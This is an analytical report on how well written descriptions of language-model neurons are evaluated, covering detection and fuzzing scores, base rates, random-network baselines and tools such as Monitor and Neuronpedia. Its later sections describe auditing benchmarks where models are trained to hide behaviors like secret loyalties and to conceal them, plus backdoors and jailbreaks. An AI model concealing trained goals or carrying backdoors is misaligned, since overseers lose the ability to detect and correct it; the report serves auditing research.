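In the detection test, a judge model is given a description and a few passages, and predicts which passages activate the unit. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the unit's activation distribution, and 20 random passages that didn't activate it. Because the groups differ in size, the score is the balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on each group. If the judge correctly classifies 40 of the 50 activating passages and 19 of the 20 others, the balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.95)/2, or 0.875.

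A judge can pass the detection test for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "evening", and its top-activating examples happen to be about Wednesday evenings. A judge given the description "days of the week" would correctly pick out these passages. Fuzzing is meant to catch this by marking tokens in each passage and asking the judge whether they fit the description. If "evening" is marked, the judge should answer no, and the description scores lower.

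Both tests take much less compute than simulation. Five passages need fewer than 800 prompt tokens, compared with about 24,000 for simulation. The average of the two test scores correlated at 0.61 with the simulation score, so the tests and simulation partly measure the same thing.

EleutherAI found that descriptions did worse on weak activations than on strong ones. In the fuzzing test, the judge was very bad at spotting wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI also warned that random passages are a weak test of precision, just as random excerpts are in simulation scoring. It tried taking the counterexamples from similar units instead, which makes the test harder.

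Descriptions of neurons in ordinary models can score poorly even on the easy version of the test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons from each of several models, then use each description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. Average accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.667 for three ordinary dense models, where guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.866 for a model whose design lets only a few neurons fire at a time. The same small model wrote all the descriptions, so the neurons themselves must account for much of the difference.

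### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges and colleagues report much better results for descriptions that research agents wrote in November 2026. They evaluated the descriptions with four tests.

On detection, the judge's accuracy against random text is 95%, far above the scores for the dense models in *Sparse Transformer*. Several things could explain the gap, including better describers, a larger subject model and different choices about which firings to test.

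**Mode classification** tests whether a judge can tell a neuron's modes apart, which matters for neurons with several roles. The test needs a baseline because most neurons have one dominant mode. If one mode accounts for 90% of a neuron's firings, a judge that always chooses it will be right 90% of the time without reading the passages.

In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues put these predictions into the network in place of the real activations. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be restored, recovering 73% of the 0.008 would lower the loss by 0.0058, or 58% of the full damage.

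Using input synthesis, a model given only descriptions of neurons wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most impressive of these because the description has to predict activation strength at particular tokens, and errors that affect the model count for more. The closest earlier measure is the ablation score, on which the best descriptions of units in an image classifier averaged only 0.07. The gap between the two figures is very large, though they aren't directly comparable because they use different baselines and activation ranges.

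The 73% reflects how well the descriptions predict a neuron's activations, not whether they also get its effect right. The network multiplies the predicted activation by the neuron's real output vector w, so the right effect follows whether or not the description mentions it. A description of the "John" neuron could predict its activations perfectly and undo all the damage without mentioning the name "John".

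The written inputs show that the descriptions identify at least one thing that activates a neuron, which many earlier descriptions did not. When EleutherAI had a model write examples for 300 descriptions of SAE units, a significant fraction of the descriptions produced no text that activated the unit. However, as in the test of MAIA's descriptions, a description that is too narrow can easily pass. A writer may also activate a neuron more strongly than the corpus text does by packing many triggers into one unnatural sentence, which would reveal little about how the neuron responds to ordinary text.

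All four tests are most informative about strong firings. Tigges and colleagues say they can describe stronger firings more precisely, so their descriptions are less reliable for weaker ones. They have good reason to emphasize strong firings, since the model depends much less on weak ones. But the 95% is probably too optimistic for an auditor who sees a neuron firing at a moderate level.

### Rare firings and false alarms

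An accuracy of 95% sounds high enough to rely on, but it can be compatible with a description that is nearly always wrong when it predicts a firing. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and a judge with the description is right 95% of the time on passages that activate the neuron and 95% of the time on passages that don't. For 100,000 passages of ordinary text, this gives:

| | Judge predicts a firing | Judge predicts no firing | Total |
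|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires strongly | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Neuron doesn't | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The judge flags 5,090 passages, but the neuron fires strongly in only 95 of them, about 2%. The detection test doesn't show this because about half of its passages are activating ones, while the real share is one in 1,000.

The share of flagged passages that really activate the neuron depends heavily on how often it fires. If it fired strongly in 3% of passages, the share would be about 37%. It depends even more on how the judge's errors are divided between missed activations and false alarms. If half the passages in a test are random, a judge could also reach 95% accuracy by recognizing 90% of the activating passages and rejecting every random one, and then every passage it flagged would be one that activates the neuron.

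| Share of non-firing passages wrongly flagged | Share of flagged passages that are real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

(The table assumes that the judge recognizes 95% of the passages in which the neuron fires.)

Telling these cases apart takes a lot of random text. A judge that made no mistakes on 100 random passages could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A researcher would need about 3,000 random passages for each neuron, all judged without a mistake, to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%.

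A quicker way is to start from the description. Huang and colleagues wrote sentences that fit each description and counted how many activated the neuron, which measured precision directly, however rarely the neuron fired. A researcher could do the same with real text by searching a corpus for passages that fit the description. Passages that almost fit would also be useful. For a neuron described as detecting Colorado, these might include passages about Utah, or about people who happen to live in Denver.

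False alarms matter more for some uses of a description than for others. An auditor who has the model can run it and read the neuron's activation instead of guessing from the text. Someone using the description to predict what the model will do on a new kind of input can't check it this way.

### Which scores can detect a bad description?

The base-rate problem also affects the scores researchers use to choose between descriptions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two checks on 18 of these scores. They started with a concept that fits a neuron well and labels marking which inputs contain it. One check made the concept too narrow by removing half of those labels at random, and the other made it too broad by adding as many wrong labels as there were right ones. Any sensible score should fall in both cases.

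The arithmetic is simple for an ideal neuron that fires on one input in 1,000 and exactly matches its concept:

| Score | Perfect description | Twice as broad | Half as broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

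Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

Balanced accuracy hardly changes when the description becomes twice as broad. The extra inputs are only 0.1% of those on which the neuron doesn't fire, so the judge is still right about the other 99.9%. So a detection test with random passages can give a description a high score even if the neuron doesn't fire on half the inputs that fit it.

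Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on ideal neurons with a range of firing rates, and on real neurons from vision and language models. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Five clearly did:

- correlation over ordinary inputs
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
- F1
- IoU
- AUPRC, a summary of precision and recall over every possible cutoff for what counts as firing

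Recall, precision, accuracy, balanced accuracy and several others failed at least one check, mostly because they can't cope with neurons that rarely fire.

The correlation also failed when half of the test inputs were top-activating examples and half were random. When the labels were doubled, the correlation fell for only 60% of the real neurons. OpenAI's simulation score for GPT-2 used this kind of sample, which helps explain how descriptions with scores above 0.8 could have a precision of 0.64. Choi and colleagues chose the descriptions in their Llama catalog using 20 strong excerpts and five random ones. That sample has an even larger share of strong excerpts, so the catalog probably contains many descriptions that are too broad.

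In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored each neuron against right and wrong descriptions. On a scale where 1 means every right pairing scores higher than every wrong one, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, and correlation on the top-and-random mixture averaged 0.66.

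Tests that generate new inputs have the opposite weakness of favoring descriptions that are too narrow, because a writer produces only some of the inputs that should activate a neuron. Goodfire's written inputs have this weakness, which is a reason to combine them with a test that penalizes narrowness.

Passing these checks is a minimum requirement. A description can have a high F1 score on one corpus and fail on another, and none of the 18 scores measures a neuron's effect on the output.

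### Scores that don't require reading the description

A test's design can also contain clues that give away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in several public evaluation systems, including the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for SAE units in GPT-2 small.

In those runs, the number of marked tokens is a clue to whether a passage is marked correctly. In correctly marked passages, the software marks only the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, or 1.9 tokens on average. In wrongly marked passages, it marks as many tokens as are typically active at any strength, or 3.6. A rule that is given the second number and only counts the marks has a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

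The judges may not have noticed the clue. When Chen removed it, the Llama judge's score stayed about the same. But if a rule that ignores the description can reach 0.969, a score of 0.838 on the same test isn't by itself good evidence that the description is accurate.

OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL has a similar problem. The files list the five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. Across 400 neurons, a rule that used only this order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. So predictions can score higher than GPT-4's by separating the excerpts with strong activations from the rest, without identifying which tokens the neuron fires on.

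Chen's remedy is to run the same test without the right description. A score counts as evidence only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description and falls below that level when the judge is given another unit's description. Some descriptions do well under these stricter conditions. On ordinary text cut at random places, one scoring model's predictions for 49 SAE units had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled.

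Chen finds that the absolute scores mean little, but not that published rankings of methods are wrong. Rankings can still be unreliable for other reasons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the corpus, the choice of activating examples, the describer and the wording of the descriptions for SAE units in two models. These choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from their test procedures, as may a difference between Goodfire's 95% and anybody else's figure.

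### Would a random network do as well?

Interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so researchers need to know how well descriptions of those networks would score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They described 100 units from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the smallest models, descriptions scored higher for the trained networks than for the random ones. The gap narrowed for larger models, and for the largest the scores overlapped.

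The descriptions of the random network may still have been correct. A random network turns each token into a consistent vector, so a unit can fire every time the word "cat" appears, and "the word 'cat'" correctly describes that unit. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence of a token, the scores fell to near chance. Units in random networks mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens, while units in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

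Detection and fuzzing scores measure whether a description fits. Scoring descriptions of a random network as well shows how much of that fit comes from the text alone. Without this baseline, many accurate descriptions like "the word 'cat'" could make a model seem better understood than it is.

The comparison sometimes clearly favors the trained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the raw dimensions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, without training an SAE. The trained models' scores averaged 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions, where chance is 0.5. In an open-ended search of the random versions, only one of 600 attempts found a feature, and it was an incoherent group of tokens including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

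Neither these features nor SAE units are MLP neurons, so results for them don't show how random neurons would score on Goodfire's tests. The most useful test would have the same agents, with the same budget, describe neurons in a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with random weights. If those descriptions also reached 90% against random text, most of the 95% score would reflect how easy the passages are to tell apart. Méloux and colleagues want such comparisons to be routine, with researchers testing each finding against an explicit alternative and reporting its uncertainty.

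### Which of the four claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that a neuron fires strongly only on inputs that fit its description. If half of the passages in Goodfire's detection test were random, 95% accuracy means the judge recognized at least 90% of the passages in which the neuron fired. This is much better than the recall of 0.50 in GPT-2 XL, though that figure also included weak firings. The evidence for the claim comes from one model and from descriptions written by agents, and there is less support for descriptions that are less expensive to produce.

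There is also fairly good evidence that descriptions can predict how strongly a neuron fires, as long as it fires strongly. It is hard to recover 73% of the restorable damage with a vague description. The evidence is worse for moderate and weak activations, and most of it suggests that descriptions become less accurate.

Less is known about whether a neuron fires on everything that fits its description. The written inputs show that some matching text activates it very strongly, but not that most matching text does. Testing random passages can't determine this for a neuron that rarely fires. The direct measurement gave a precision of 0.64 for GPT-2 XL. A similar measurement for current neurons would be more informative than another detection score.

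The claim about effects has the least support, because most descriptions are about what makes a neuron fire. A neuron's effect can still be predictable from other evidence. When Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions, their top-activating passages and a readout of what they add to the output, the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. But because the selection used all three sources, the result doesn't show that the descriptions alone would have been enough. Descriptions are best read as statements about when a neuron fires until they routinely cover its output and researchers test that part by intervention.

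## Can people use the descriptions to understand or predict a model?

Descriptions can suggest why a model made a mistake, and at least one user has corrected a wrong answer by switching off neurons they had identified from the descriptions. Neurons selected partly by their descriptions have also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. But the most relevant controlled studies either combine the descriptions with other evidence or test something other than neurons, so it isn't known how much the descriptions contribute.

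### From a database to a short report

A person who wants to know why a model gave an answer can't read the description of every active neuron. People who study image models have the same problem. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* quotes a 2018 article by Olah and colleagues, who wanted interfaces to be "human scale, rather than overwhelming dumps of information".

Turning a database of neuron descriptions into a short summary takes four steps. A program selects the neurons that matter to the output, groups related ones, and summarizes each group. The reader then checks the summaries against passages that activate the neurons. For the question about Dallas and its state capital, Arora and colleagues narrowed 257 neurons to 23 and sorted them into six groups. Six labels are easy to read, but each step can lose information.

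Selection drops small contributions, even when they add up to a large one. Two thousand neurons that each contributed 0.05% of an output's score would together contribute as much as 100 neurons at 1% each, but the 0.5% cutoff for the Dallas question would remove all 2,000. The selection also depends on the chosen output, so a reader who learns why the model wrote "Austin" doesn't learn what else the model was computing at the time.

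The simplest way to group neurons is by the wording of their descriptions. Choi and colleagues give this as a main reason for having descriptions, since they let a program search, cluster and edit neurons by meaning. But errors in the descriptions carry over into the groups. If the database describes a Colorado neuron as a Texas neuron, it will join the Texas group and look like further evidence for Texas.

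A program can also group units by when they are active. Goodfire did this with SAE units in an image model, using a method called non-negative matrix factorization. It approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few groups, which can add to each other but never subtract. Suppose three neurons have these activations on three tokens:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
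| "Houston" | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| "governor" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "Austin" | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two groups, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), are enough to rebuild the table. "Houston" is twice the first group, "governor" is the second, and "Austin" is the sum of the two, so a person might label the groups "Texas" and "government". Gated neurons can have negative activations, so each neuron's positive and negative activations would need separate columns. This method doesn't use the descriptions, so a bad description can't put a neuron in the wrong group. However, neurons that are active together may have opposite effects on the output, and someone has to choose the number of groups.

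A summary of a group of neurons can hide differences in their effects. Suppose nine neurons in a group labeled "Texas" raise the score of "Austin" and three lower it. The label fits all twelve, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the group as a whole made "Austin" more likely.

Reading the underlying passages can expose a bad description or a misleading label, but only for neurons that are still in the report.

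### Correcting a letter count with Monitor

Choi and colleagues made their catalog of Llama neurons at Transluce, which released it in October 2024 with an interface called Monitor. Monitor groups the neurons that are active in a conversation, and a user can strengthen or suppress a whole group to see how the model's answer changes.

In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, an early user described asking Llama "How many rs are in berry?" and getting the answer zero. Some of the neuron groups in Monitor were related to currency and Indian cities, which makes sense because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The user had been trying to debug letter-counting errors with SAEs for a while, and found that this fix resembled one for another common mistake, comparing 9.8 with 9.11.

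The descriptions were useful here because they suggested a cause that few people would think of. The change in the answer is evidence that at least some of the suppressed neurons affected it. But it doesn't prove that Llama had confused the letter with the currency, because suppressing those neurons might make "two" more likely whatever the question. To check, the user could have kept them suppressed and asked about "car", which has one r, and "strawberry", which has three. Suppressing other neurons that were just as active would show whether this particular group mattered.

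Trying several groups until one works also makes success less informative. If a user tries ten irrelevant groups, and suppressing each has a one-in-five chance of making the model answer correctly, the chance that at least one appears to fix the mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. People are also more likely to post about a repair that worked than one that didn't.

Anyone can test the rupee explanation without looking at neurons. If the abbreviation is the problem, Llama should do better on "How many times does the letter r appear in berry?" and should often fail on "How many rs are in cherry?" Correct predictions about these new questions would be better evidence than the original fix, because the user didn't have them in mind when forming the explanation.

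The group labels could also be wrong. Like the "bible" neurons that fired on unrelated text, some of the "currency" neurons may have other functions, which suppressing them would also stop. A user who kept them suppressed might get correct letter counts but worse answers about prices in Mumbai.

### Looking up neurons in public tools

The catalog behind Monitor covers one small model from 2024. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, covers many more models. In November 2026 it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million descriptions from its community. Even if each description were for a different one of these neurons, only 15% of the neurons would have one.

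Neuronpedia also has SAE units and other directions, and its search covers more than 50 million items in all. A user can ask several kinds of question:

| Question | What the user gets | Role of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which units are about deception? | Units whose descriptions are similar in meaning to the query | The search depends on them entirely |
| Which units respond to this sentence? | The units with the strongest activations when the model runs on it | They help the user read the results |
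| What does this unit do? | Top-activating examples, the tokens it makes more likely, how often it fires, and a box for testing new text | They are one source among several |
| What happens if I turn it up? | Text that the model generates with the change | None |

Searching the descriptions for a topic can return mostly wrong results even if nearly all the descriptions are right. Suppose 50 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B concern deception, and the database has correct descriptions for 48 of them. If it also has descriptions that wrongly mention deception for one in 1,000 of the other neurons, a search returns about 459 wrong results along with the 48 right ones, so fewer than one in ten is right. Running a sentence that involves deception through the model avoids this problem, but it also finds neurons that respond to something else in the sentence.

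A published description may be untested. Neuronpedia describes one SAE unit for Llama 3.1 8B as "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", which could fit much of the text on the internet. GPT-4o-mini wrote the description using OpenAI's 2023 prompt format, and the page is labeled "No Scores". The examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens would probably appear about three times. Users can request a new description from Claude Haiku 4.5 and try other text on the page.

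Tigges and colleagues published a neuron atlas for readers to explore with their November 2026 paper. Cammarata also put his retrained version of InceptionV1 online for people to browse. Anyone using Goodfire's descriptions to explain a particular output needs to know how strong the neuron's activation is compared with its other activations, because the descriptions are most precise for the top and bottom 3%. If the top 3% of a neuron's activations start at 4, its description is a fairly good guide to an activation of 9 but a much less certain guide to an activation of 1.5.

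### How errors add up

If a report depends on 100 descriptions, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, then on average five are wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of descriptions, including the 23 and 257 neurons from the Dallas question.

| Descriptions | Average number wrong at 95% | Chance all are right at 95% | Chance all are right at 99% |
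|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 23 | about 1 | 31% | 79% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 257 | about 13 | 1 in 530,000 | 8% |

The 95% in this example is an assumption, not the 95% accuracy from Goodfire's detection test.

Spot checks help less than one might expect. If five of the 100 descriptions are wrong and the reader checks ten at random, there is a 58% chance that all ten are right, and the reader may conclude that the whole report is reliable.

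How much the errors matter depends on how the report uses the descriptions. If a conclusion needs three descriptions to be right, such as one for each step from Dallas to Texas to Austin, it has an 86% chance of being right. But several neurons often have similar roles, and then one wrong description may not matter. Suppose the 100 descriptions support 20 claims, with five neurons for each claim, and a claim is right if at least three of its five descriptions are. Each claim then has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the chance that all 20 are right is about 98%.

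The facts that Shone and Dunlap studied usually depended on many neurons for related concepts, which is some evidence of this kind of redundancy. A reader who misunderstands one of these neurons could still get the right idea from the others. But redundancy also makes experiments harder to interpret, because if someone suppresses one group of neurons and another group still supplies the answer, the first group will look irrelevant even though it normally contributes.

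The 98% figure also depends on the errors being independent, and they often won't be. A tool that uses only the text before each firing, as Cammarata's audit tool did, could misdescribe all five neurons behind a claim in the same way. Suppose each description still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but four of those five percentage points come from mistakes that affect all five neurons at once. On average, five descriptions are still wrong, but the chance that all 20 claims are right falls from 98% to 44%.

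Grouping neurons by description makes the problem worse. A neuron with a wrong description is put in a group that matches the mistake, so the descriptions in each group appear to agree however many of them are wrong. Agreement would be better evidence that the descriptions are right if a program first grouped the neurons by their activations or output vectors and the reader looked at the descriptions afterward, because a wrong description would then disagree with the others in its group.

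### Do auditors find more with this kind of help?

A direct way to measure usefulness would be to give an auditor a model with a hidden behavior that the researchers already know, and compare how often the auditor finds it with and without the descriptions. Anthropic has built most of what this test would need. Its benchmark has 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models were then trained not to disclose these behaviors. Before this second round of training, one set of models disclosed their behavior on more than half of the test prompts, and the most effective version of the training reduced that rate to under 2%. An investigator agent questions each model over many turns, using tools that researchers provide. Researchers could add neuron descriptions to those tools and count how many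 more hidden behaviors the agent finds.

Shone and Dunlap came closest to running such a test on neurons. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to build methods for finding what the fine-tuning had taught. The models they studied had three kinds of problem:

- a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more broadly
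- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait

Researchers report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in a model. But the neurons weren't chosen by their descriptions alone, so the result doesn't show whether the auditor would have done worse without the descriptions.

Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so they are most useful to someone who has no labels. The researchers also studied models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden. A quiz alone might not reveal this, because a model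 can give the same wrong answer whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

The clearest evidence that written descriptions of a model's internals can help an auditor comes from a method that doesn't use individual neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) trained one language model to turn a whole residual stream vector into text and another to reconstruct the vector from that text. On a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents given these texts did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Each text describes the whole vector at one token, so nobody has to select and group hundreds of neurons. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and doesn't directly reward faithful or readable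 text, so these texts need testing as well.

An agent may not need a written description. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. The differences revealed the topic even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. According to a summary on Papernotes, an agent given these differences succeeded 91% of the time, more than twice as often as agents without access to the model's internals. However, in an abstract on the website of MATS, a research fellowship program, Minder's group warns that models trained this narrowly may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. The same concern applies to any audit that uses models with a secret trained into them, because the secret may be unusually easy to find.

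Descriptions also have to be better than asking the model a lot of questions. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, very simple agents reliably found interesting differences in behavior between two models by writing their own prompts. Earlier studies had mostly compared models on a fixed set of prompts, which can miss rare differences. Tests should therefore compare an auditor who has neuron descriptions with an agent that has the same budget and can choose its own prompts.

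None of these comparisons tests whether people do better with neuron descriptions than without them. The image-classifier experiments with 481 people didn't test whether written descriptions help people predict what a language model will do.

### Would reading the prompt be enough?

Even a correct description may fail the test that testingthewaters proposed, which is whether an explanation tells a person more than reading the prompt would.

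One way to run the test would be to have two groups of people predict what a model will do. The first group reads the prompt, and the second also gets descriptions of the neurons that mattered. Let q₁ be the probability that the first group assigned to what the model actually did, and q₂ the probability from the second group. The information that the descriptions added is ln(q₂/q₁), averaged over many prompts. With made-up probabilities, two of this report's examples might look like this:

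| Prompt | Model's answer | q₁ | q₂ | ln(q₂/q₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The parents" | "are" | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "How many rs are in berry?" | "zero" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 |

For the first prompt, an accurate description such as "plural nouns" could add almost nothing, because anyone who knows English already expects "are". For the second, learning that neurons for Indian currency were active might make a strange answer seem more plausible. A misleading description would give a negative number. A third group would read descriptions from an unrelated prompt, to test whether extra reading alone changes people's predictions.

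In this version of the test, the descriptions may simply reveal the answer, because some neurons in the last layers directly raise the score of the next token. Whoever recorded the activations has also already run the model and could have read its output. A better test would give people descriptions from one prompt and have them predict the model's behavior on another, as with the question about "cherry". This is also closer to what testingthewaters wants from interpretability, which is to predict behavior in new situations and not just explain it in familiar ones.

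testingthewaters lists five kinds of text that would be especially interesting to try:

| Kind of text | Examples |
|---|---|
| Patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt | Recent observations from a randomly generated environment whose true state is hidden, with a request to predict the next one |
| Gibberish | Random words or phrases strung together |
| Glitch tokens and sequences | "solidgoldmagikarp", or other strings that set off strange behavior |
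| Text that developers emphasize late in training | System prompts, and constitutions that set out how a model should behave |
| Jailbreaks and other malicious prompts | Requests written to get around safety training |

Reading the prompt should help least on some of these texts. A reader can't tell from a glitch token that it will make a model behave strangely, or from a constitution how much training on it changed the model. Descriptions could therefore add more here than on ordinary prose, but they may also be less accurate, since describers usually work from ordinary web pages and conversations. In the random environment, the model has to learn rules that exist only in that prompt, so a description such as "lists of numbers" could be correct about when a neuron fires and still not help people predict the next observation.

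When a jailbreak hides a harmful request inside a story, a reader may recognize the request but not know whether the model will refuse it. If neurons for dangerous requests fire strongly and neurons for refusals don't, the neurons' descriptions might help the reader predict that the model will comply.
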